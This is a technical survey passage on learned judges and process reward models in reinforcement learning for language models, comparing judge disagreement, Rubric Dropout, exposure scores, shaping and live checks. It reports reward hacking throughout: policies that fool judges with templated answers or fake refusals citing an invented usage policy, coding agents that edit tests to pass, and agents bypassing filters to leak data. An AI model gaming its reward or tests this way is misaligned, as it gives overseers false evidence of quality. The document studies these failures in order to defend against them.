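When two judges score a policy's answers differently at one point in training, the gap may reflect a constant difference between the judges, the policy exploiting one of them, or both. Repeating the comparison during training can help separate these. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models online to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both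 graded the policy's answers on benchmarks outside the training data. Claude cost about 20 times as much, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for every training example.

For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

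Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain this pattern. If GPT-4o-mini always scored answers 30 points too high, its curve would sit 30 points higher but would still rise and fall with true quality. The argument also works if GPT-4o-mini accepts a fixed share α of unmet criteria. With true quality g, its score would be

g + α(1 − g).

If α = 0.4 and true quality falls from 31% to 28%, GPT-4o-mini's score falls from 58.6% to 56.8%, and the gap widens from 27.6 to 28.8 points. A constant error rate can therefore widen the gap, but it can't make a judge's score rise while true quality falls. If the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rate must have changed with the policy.

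The changed errors could still be Claude's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and also examined the answers directly. Late in training, many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer ran to the length limit. GPT-4o-mini also accepted many criteria that Claude rejected, but the reverse was rare, never exceeding 3.1% of criteria. A single agreement rate would not have shown this difference.

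Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the grading criteria at each training step, so a policy that satisfies one criterion with a template earns nothing for it whenever that criterion is missing. At each step, all answers to the same question are graded on the same criteria, so they remain comparable. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

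The gap between the judges shrank from 40.3 to 38.4 points and from 37.2 to 29.5 points, so most of it remained. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together improved results further. The method needs a judge with several separate criteria, so it doesn't apply directly to a PRM that gives one score per step.

A policy can also fool both judges, and the gap may then stay small. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to score answers to general requests and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The small judges then supplied rewards for online RL, and gpt-oss-120b evaluated the resulting policies.

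With the judges that scored immediately, the second judge, gpt-oss-120b, revealed the problem because its scores fell while the reward rose. With the reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, and the policies appeared excellent. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1 also overrated the policies. In its comparisons on creative-writing tasks, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

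The judges in this experiment were less independent than they appeared. The reasoning judges were Qwen models but had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, so a policy that exploited them might easily exploit gpt-oss-120b too. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also both come from OpenAI. The experiment shows that an exploit can transfer to judges that weren't used in training, but not that it would work on every other model family. A person who read a few of the highest-scoring answers would probably have noticed the refusals immediately, which is another reason for the human check to include cases where the judges agree.

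### Finding the errors most likely to spread

An audit can find many ways to fool a judge without showing which ones matter for a particular policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose an exposure score for this purpose:

exposure = number of responses per training step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. It produces one worthless pattern in 2% of responses, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time. The pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded examples per step. A second worthless pattern, which the policy produces in 0.3% of responses and the judge accepts 90% of the time, has an exposure of about 0.7. The first pattern is therefore more likely to spread, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

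Lyu and colleagues tested the score with seven judges that compared maths answers with a reference answer. They measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce these answers at different rates and trained it online against the judges. The policy began to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of worthless answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest frequency in two.

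Predictions that Lyu and colleagues recorded before training were also correct in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one of the patterns, and in all six runs in which the policy had learned only two patterns. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

The experiment had to use fine-tuning to make the patterns artificially common at the start. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, and policies that had not learned them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The score also covers only patterns that someone has thought to test. It predicts which of these the policy exploits first, but in some runs another pattern with a higher acceptance rate took over later.

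Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to which judge was safer. One judge assessed 97.9% of these answers correctly, and the model it was built from assessed 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the other in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the worthless answers.

With a fixed log, the same multiplication gives the number of bad examples in the training data. If a pattern appears in 2% of 10,000 logged attempts and the PRM accepts it 60% of the time, the policy will learn from about 120 bad examples. The developer should measure the pattern's frequency again before using the trained policy to collect a new log.

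### Using the second model as a reward

If a second model can find errors in the reward, a developer may want to train on its judgments directly. Liu tried this with several models. Each model solved the problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common final answer counted as correct. A model that solves the problem itself can't be swayed by a fluent but wrong argument, which can mislead a model that only judges.

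The method did well at choosing from 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written:

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B's own most common answer | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| One model scores each solution | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 32.3% |
| Agreement between four families | 96.6% | 35.9% |

The advantage over the 72B PRM on GPQA is within the margin of error, and that PRM was trained for maths. When Liu used agreement to choose generated solutions for fine-tuning, 1.5B and 7B models achieved most of the gain they would have had from true labels.

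A developer could label a log of maths solutions in this way before training. But the method checks only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step still passes. It also requires answers that a program can compare. For open-ended agent tasks, a second model would have to judge the work itself, which brings back the problems already described.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards each token by the log probability a second model assigns it, so the policy gets more reward for text that is more predictable to that model. Cross-model entropy works with open-ended text and requires neither labels nor written verdicts.

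Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained online with a verifier from Google's Gemma family, beat its untrained version in 70.0% of comparisons. The win rate was 63.0% when Qwen2.5-0.5B served as its own verifier and 55.8% when the verifier had random weights. The Gemma verifier was also larger, so the difference in family may not explain the whole improvement over the Qwen verifier, although a larger Qwen verifier did not improve the result.

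Predictable text isn't necessarily correct, so a common misconception could earn a high reward and a correct but unusual step could earn a low one. Gorbett and Shirazi tested only policies with up to 1.5 billion parameters, relied on other language models for evaluation, and did not test whether longer training would make the policy imitate the verifier's style. For an audit, the measure may be more useful for choosing which steps to check. The second model can process the log once, and the developer can first check steps that have high PRM scores but low probability under the second model. This would still miss errors that score high on both.

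A model that supplies rewards can no longer provide an independent audit, because training favours whatever that model overrates. High scores from it after training are therefore weak evidence of quality. Lee and colleagues kept their reference judges out of the reward for this reason. A developer who adds a model from a second family to the reward needs a third judge, or more human checks, for the audit.

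### Acting on the results

Steps that the PRM and the auditing model score differently are worth checking before training. If people confirm that the PRM overrated a step, the developer can relabel it and search the log for similar ones. A cluster of related errors matters more than the same number of scattered ones, because training will teach the policy the habit they share. If checking every disagreement costs too much, the developer can leave the disputed steps out of training, but this may remove unusual good steps that only the PRM scored correctly.

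Agreement between the two models justifies using the scores only to the extent that human checks confirm the judgments they agree on. If people examine 100 randomly chosen agreements and find no errors, the error rate among agreements is probably below 3%. With 300 checks and no errors, the limit falls to about 1%. These limits apply only to the kind of data people checked, so a result from short maths solutions wouldn't cover long agent attempts.

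After training, the developer can compare how both judges' scores have changed between the log and the new policy's attempts at similar tasks. Suppose the average scores were 0.60 from the PRM and 0.50 from the auditor on the log:

| Scores on the new policy's attempts | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| PRM 0.80, auditor 0.68 | The policy has improved, or it has learned something that both judges overrate |
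| PRM 0.80, auditor 0.48 | The policy has learned something that the PRM overrates, or the auditor misjudges the new style |

The gap in the first row has grown only from 0.10 to 0.12, which is less worrying than the second row but doesn't establish an improvement. In both cases, the developer should have people read some of the highest-scoring attempts, and should check real outcomes wherever the task allows.

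## Live feedback compared with the learned judge, and ways to combine them

When two models disagree about a step, either may be wrong, and both may be wrong even when they agree. Live feedback doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so it can expose an error that every judge missed. If an ALFWorld agent puts a cold mug in the cabinet and reports that it is hot, a PRM and its auditor may both accept the report, but the game will not register a success.

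Live feedback can also test a learned judge's verdicts on single steps. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) had a judge mark the first wrong step in 800 failed maths solutions. The policy then tried each problem four times from just before the marked step and four times from just after it, and its answers were checked against the answer key. Including the marked step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a randomly chosen step hardly changed it. This suggests that, on average, the steps the judge marked did make the policy more likely to fail.

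Almost all the experiments below use online RL. They show to what extent a learned judge can replace live feedback while a policy generates new samples, and their results apply only indirectly to fixed data.

### Learned judges against rules and answer keys

Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge with live feedback by training computer-use agents in OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop applications. In some runs, the reward came from OSWorld's rules, which check the state of the application after an attempt. In others, it came from SeekJudge, which stayed frozen and scored the recorded screenshots and actions. They used OSWorld's rules to measure success in every run.

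Averaged over two starting models and three groups of tasks, the policies trained with SeekJudge completed 29.8% of test tasks, compared with 26.5% for those trained with the rules. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. On the training tasks, however, the rule-trained policies did better by more than 7 points. They may have learned details of those tasks that didn't carry over to new ones.

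For these runs, Wan and colleagues had fitted SeekJudge's last stage, which combines several ratings of an attempt into one score, on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy, using labels from the rules. They therefore repeated one experiment with a version fitted only on existing benchmarks of judges, which contained no attempts by the policy. On tasks in Impress, a program for making slides, this version led to 36.5% test success, compared with 30.4% for the rules and 38.8% for the version fitted with the rules' labels. Repeated runs typically differ from their average by about 2 points, so the 6-point gap between the single runs with the new version and the rules is probably real, though it comes from only one model and one application.

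The step scores contributed less than these figures might suggest. SeekJudge's reward adds the average step score to a score for the whole attempt. On Impress, this reward gave 38.8% success, compared with 35.9% for pass-or-fail verdicts from the same judge. When Wan and colleagues also credited each step with its own score, as a typical PRM method would, test success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across the six settings, with no consistent gain.

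To look for reward hacking, they had both the judge and the rules assess every training attempt. If J is the share of attempts that the judge passes and G is the share that the rules pass, then

unconfirmed rise = (increase in J) − (increase in G).

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 training steps. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are two other learned judges.

| Reward | Increase in J | Increase in G | Unconfirmed rise |
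|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

If the judge's error rates were constant, J would rise by less than G, as explained earlier for Rubric Dropout. A larger rise in J than in G therefore means that the judge's errors changed as the policy learned. With CUAJudge, most of the apparent progress came from such changes.

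The measure treats the rules as correct, but they sometimes aren't. In the blind re-check described earlier, a model judge disagreed with the rules in 71 cases, and people sided with the judge in 48 of them. That judge was a different, much more expensive model, so the result doesn't show how much of SeekJudge's 4.2 points was real success that the rules missed.

Maths problems allow a cleaner comparison, because an answer key contains fewer mistakes. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B online for 100 steps on 5,584 problems, varying only the reward between runs. Their judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing the key. They had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of the answers it rated 0.8 would be correct. They used the same underlying model without this training as an ordinary judge.

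| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the answer key gives an upper bound on the gain, and training with coin-flip rewards gives a baseline. The baseline is needed because Qwen models can improve at maths even when their rewards are random, according to 2025 work on "spurious rewards" cited by Agnihotri and Kapoor. RL may strengthen useful habits that a model already has, whatever the reward measures. Without the coin-flip run, a reader couldn't tell whether the judge had taught the policy anything. Here the baseline is low, so nearly all of the 4.6-point gain came from the judge's information. The shuffled-score control described earlier serves the same purpose for offline training.

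The calibrated judge matched the answer key to within about 1.8 points either way. Its average score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the judge, built by Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company, was about 15 times the size of the policy and could probably solve most of these problems itself. The experiment also used one training run per reward, and each run lasted only 100 steps, while Cheng and colleagues' policy took roughly 270 to start exploiting their PRM.

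The judge did less well on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts, and trained on them for 50 steps with a reward that also gave partial credit for correct early steps. Training with the judge reached 74.1% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key. One run of each is too few to establish a gap this small, but the judge's probabilities were clearly too high, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right. The judge had been calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and that calibration didn't hold where most answers were wrong.

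### Why more training doesn't remove a judge's bias

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of error for agents that write machine-learning code for data-science competitions. Running the code takes far longer than writing it, so they had a language model, which they call a world model, read the code and predict its score. The prediction equals the true score plus random noise and a systematic error b, whose size is at most B.

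Their theorem limits the gap between the best possible average score and the trained policy's average score after T updates:

gap ≤ (1 − γμ/4)ᵀ Δ₀ + O(M²B²) + O(γV).

Δ₀ is the gap before training, γ is the size of each update, and V is the variance of the updates, including the world model's noise. μ and M describe the shape of the learning problem, and O( ) omits constant factors. The first term shrinks as training continues. If γμ is 0.04, that term shrinks by 1% per update and is below 1% of its original size after 500 updates. Smaller updates reduce the noise term. The bias term doesn't depend on T or γ, so longer training and smaller updates don't reduce it.

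The same reasoning applies to any learned judge that replaces the true reward, including a PRM whose scores a developer has combined into one number per attempt. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a biased judge doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. If a judge overrates every attempt by 0.2, B is 0.2, yet the policy still learns correctly because training compares attempts. Bias does harm when it changes which attempt scores higher. The proof also assumes that training can't get stuck far from the best policy, which nobody has established for language models.

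To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues run the code for about 10% of the groups of attempts during training. They use these real scores in two ways:

- They fit a curve that converts predicted scores to real ones, and refit it at every training step.
- They give the groups with real scores more weight, and increase that weight when the corrected predictions become less accurate.

Under some further conditions, the bias term then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. The curve can change the size of the difference between two predicted scores, but it can't reverse their order. If the world model scores the wrong solution higher, the policy can therefore learn of the error only from the real runs.

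The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B performed on two sets of competitions outside its training data. The scores are average percentiles on the competitions' leaderboards.

| Training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every solution run | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| World model only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| World model and 10% real runs, no correction | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| World model and 10% real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

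Adding real runs without the corrections helped only a little. With the corrections, the policy did better than it did when using real execution throughout, at less than a third of the cost. The pattern was the same for a 4B model.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm, with rewards closer to those of a PRM. A learned model rated progress in eight frames of each attempt, and the simulator gave a success or failure result at the end. The success rate rose from 37.4% to 38.3% with the final result alone, 39.2% with the progress ratings alone, and 41.2% with both.

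### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

A developer can also choose when to use each source of reward. In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues use a PRM only when the policy can't learn from an answer check. The policy learns from differences in reward between several solutions to the same problem, so the answer check doesn't help when all of them are wrong. This happens often on hard problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time.

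For these groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the solution. It then subtracts the group's average of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, the PRM has no influence.

The averages below cover six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, calculated from the separate results that Agrawal and colleagues report:

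| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate mattered more than the way of combining step scores. Most of VeriGate's 3-point advantage over the answer check came from AMC, a small set of competition problems. An improved answer-check method without a PRM averaged 26.6%, so the step scores may have added only about a point.

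Even with the gate, VeriGate uses the PRM often. Before training, the 1.5B policy got no reward on 45.6% of problems in MATH and 82.9% in a harder set. Every sampled solution to these problems was wrong, so the answer check can't be used to correct the PRM's ranking of them. VeriGate's credits also bring back some of the problem with summed scores. If one wrong solution has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5, the first step of the longer solution gets positive credit and the first step of the shorter one gets none. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group equally doesn't affect VeriGate, but padding changes the sums unequally.

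Some evidence suggests that VeriGate's policy exploited the PRM less. When the PRM's product was the only reward, the policy's solutions received average scores of 0.51 from the PRM used in training and 0.03 from another PRM. VeriGate's received 0.20 and 0.14, a smaller gap. Accuracy was below 2% in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show that VeriGate's policy solved more problems.

Agnihotri and Kapoor combined the two rewards more simply. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned at most 0.5, depending on how much of the solution came before the first mistake. On the hard problems this gave 75.7% on MATH-500, close to the 75.3% from the answer key alone.

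### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, mentioned earlier in connection with *HarnessMDP*, adds step rewards in a way that cancels over a complete attempt. If Φ(s) is any score for a situation s, the bonus for moving from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is

Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ),

where γ is now the discount on later rewards and Φ is zero once the attempt has ended. With γ = 1, the bonuses along any attempt add up to −Φ(s₁), which depends only on the starting situation.

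Here are two attempts at the same task, each with three steps. Φ is a PRM's estimate of the chance of success, which is 0.5 at the start.

| | Right attempt | Wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| PRM's score after each step | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome plus the raw scores | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Potential-based bonuses | −0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.9 |
| Outcome plus the bonuses | 0.5 | −0.5 |

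The PRM's scores for both attempts are badly wrong. Adding the raw scores makes the incorrect attempt look better, but with potential-based bonuses the correct one stays ahead by exactly 1, as it would without a PRM.

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea by subtracting the attempt's average PRM score from each step's score. The step rewards then add up to zero, so an attempt earns nothing extra for a long series of steps that the PRM scores highly. They tested this on about 84,000 logged solutions with step labels, without training a policy. When they added the original step labels to the outcome reward, 3.2% of the solutions were wrong but had the highest total for their question. After the correction, no wrong solution had the highest total. This follows from the arithmetic, because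 each total then equals the outcome reward. The test therefore mainly shows that the original labels would have rewarded some wrong solutions.

Whether the protection works in training depends on how the method assigns credit. Many methods credit a step only with the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose the first two steps of a solution score 0, and the last step can either score 1 and give a wrong answer or score −1 and give a right one. After subtracting the solution's average step score, the wrong last step gets 2/3. The right one gets −2/3 plus an outcome reward of 1, for a total of 1/3, so the method would favour the wrong step. Potential-based bonuses avoid this because the remaining bonuses from any situation add up to the same amount whatever the policy does next.

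Both forms of shaping need a true outcome reward for every attempt. If a log contains only PRM scores, subtracting the average gives every attempt a total of zero, so the totals no longer distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

### Checking answers on a tenth of the problems

Live checks may be practical for only part of the data. Cheng and colleagues, whose method credits steps with the lowest PRM score, also ran a version that checked answers to about 800 of their 8,000 problems. The PRM scored every solution, and a correct answer to one of the 800 problems earned an extra reward of 1.

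For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.3% with this mixture, 49.3% with the PRM alone and 48.3% with answer checks on every problem. Most of the improvement came from AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the mixture and 60.0% with either reward alone. Those percentages fit a set of 40 problems, which would make the difference nine problems. Without AMC23, the three averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The mixture had a clearer advantage with the other two policies, where it beat the PRM alone by about 2.5 points, excluding AMC23.

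The better argument for the mixture is stability. Training stayed about as steady as with answer checks alone, whereas every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems might be enough, depending on how much a bad habit raises the PRM's reward. Suppose the policy gets 70% of answers right, then picks up a habit that makes them all wrong. Its answer reward falls by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per problem on average. If the habit raises the PRM's reward by more than that, the total reward still goes up.

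This may be why answer checks sometimes failed to protect training. Checking a tenth of the answers did not stop training with summed PRM scores from collapsing early. In the experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, policies trained with a supervised PRM and the same share of answers checked still ended up writing empty answers. A developer therefore has to consider the size of the PRM's reward as well as the number of checks.

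### Updating the judge or letting it investigate

Live outcomes can also correct the PRM itself. Choudhury did this by retraining his PRM between rounds of policy training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do it at every training step with a method called iStar:

1. The policy makes eight new attempts at each task, and an outcome check separates good attempts from bad ones.
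2. The PRM, which starts as a copy of the policy in most of the experiments, trains on pairs of good and bad attempts with the DPO loss.
3. Each action gets an implicit reward of the kind described earlier, β log [π_PRM(a | s) / π_old(a | s)], where π_old is the policy that made the attempts.
4. The policy trains on a combination of these step rewards and the outcome reward.

The PRM thus always learns from the kind of attempts it scores. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar completed 86.5% of tasks, compared with 77.4% for the same RL method with outcome rewards alone. In a visual puzzle game, the figures were 91.7% and 86.3%. These are averages of three runs.

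The correction is only as accurate as the outcome check. SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each agent pursues a private goal, has no exact test of success, so GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10. iStar raised the average score on hard scenarios from 7.92 to 8.06 when a Llama policy talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. If the outcome score comes from a model, constant retraining keeps the PRM up to date with the policy's style but can also train the PRM to repeat that model's mistakes.

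Another option is to let the judge gather its own evidence. Wan and colleagues describe two judges, ProRe and VAGEN, that examine the live environment after an attempt ends. If an agent reports that it has changed a setting, such a judge could open the settings page to check. This should help against false reports, since the judge no longer depends on the agent's account. The value of these judges as a training reward is less clear. According to Wan and colleagues, ProRe's developers left RL to future work, and VAGEN's developers compared it only with other learned rewards and the untrained policy.

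Some of these methods could work with a log, if it contains the right information:

| Method | Can it work from a log alone? |
|---|---|
| Step scores only when every attempt fails (Agrawal and colleagues) | Yes, if the log has several attempts per task with true outcomes |
| Potential-based shaping and the version by Forbes and colleagues | Yes, if the log has a true outcome for every attempt |
| Answer checks on a tenth of the problems (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes, if part of the log has true outcomes or can still be checked |
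| World model with some real runs (Yang and colleagues) | Only in part, since the correction can't follow the policy as it changes |
| PRM updated with the policy (Liu and colleagues) | No, it needs new attempts and outcomes |
| Judge that examines the environment | No, unless someone saved the state of the environment after each attempt |

Forbes and colleagues used logged data only to compare totals. The other methods' training results all come from online RL, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that these methods would help in offline training.

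### Estimating success without a live trial

A developer may hope to avoid live trials by estimating the new policy's performance from the log. This is called off-policy evaluation. Its simplest form uses the ratio u from the coverage bound, which is the new policy's probability of an attempt divided by the logging policy's. The estimate is

average of u × r over the logged attempts,

where r is each attempt's recorded reward. Attempts that the new policy would make more often count for more.

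Off-policy evaluation estimates whatever r measures. In the earlier example of four logged attempts, strong weighting with β = 0.1 produced a policy with an average judge score of 0.87 and a true success rate of 0.28. If r is the judge's score, off-policy evaluation gives 0.87, which correctly predicts the policy's average judge score but is far above its true success rate. More data or a better estimation method would not close that gap. If r is the true outcome, the same calculation gives 0.28, the true success rate.

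Some methods avoid the ratios by training a value function on the logged rewards and using it to predict the new policy's results. They have the same problem, because the value function also learns to predict the judge's score.

Even true outcomes may not be enough to evaluate a policy that has moved far from the data. An estimate from n logged attempts is roughly as precise as one from n/C live trials, where C is the coverage coefficient. With C = 100, 10,000 logged attempts are equivalent to about 100 live trials. With C = 21,000, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-token text, they are equivalent to less than one. The estimate also leaves out any behavior of the new policy that never appears in the log.

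Off-policy evaluation with true outcomes is still useful for rejecting weak policies before anyone runs them. Of these tests, only a live trial shows what happens in situations the log doesn't contain.

### When live feedback is wrong or harmful

Live checks also make mistakes. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with human verdicts, the rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that people judged successful, and 16.2% of the attempts the rules accepted were failures. SeekJudge accepted 79.2% of the successful attempts, but 25.8% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Wan and colleagues also point out that a stored answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, can go out of date.

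A policy can learn to exploit mistakes in an answer check or a test, just as it can exploit a PRM's. The repetitive answers that ended one of Cheng and colleagues' runs had passed the answer check. A coding agent that can edit its own test file can pass even more easily, by changing the tests. Replacing a PRM with a test changes which errors a policy can exploit, so someone still has to read a sample of the attempts that pass.

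Live training can also do harm before it produces a useful policy, because the agent's mistakes have real effects. An agent with internet access might bypass a filter and send private data to an outside service.

An agent that trains only on a log can't cause harm through live actions during training, because nobody executes its actions. But it first acts live after training, when its behavior is already formed. A developer can limit the danger by running the first trials in a copy of the environment, with no access to real accounts or outside systems, while people monitor the agent.
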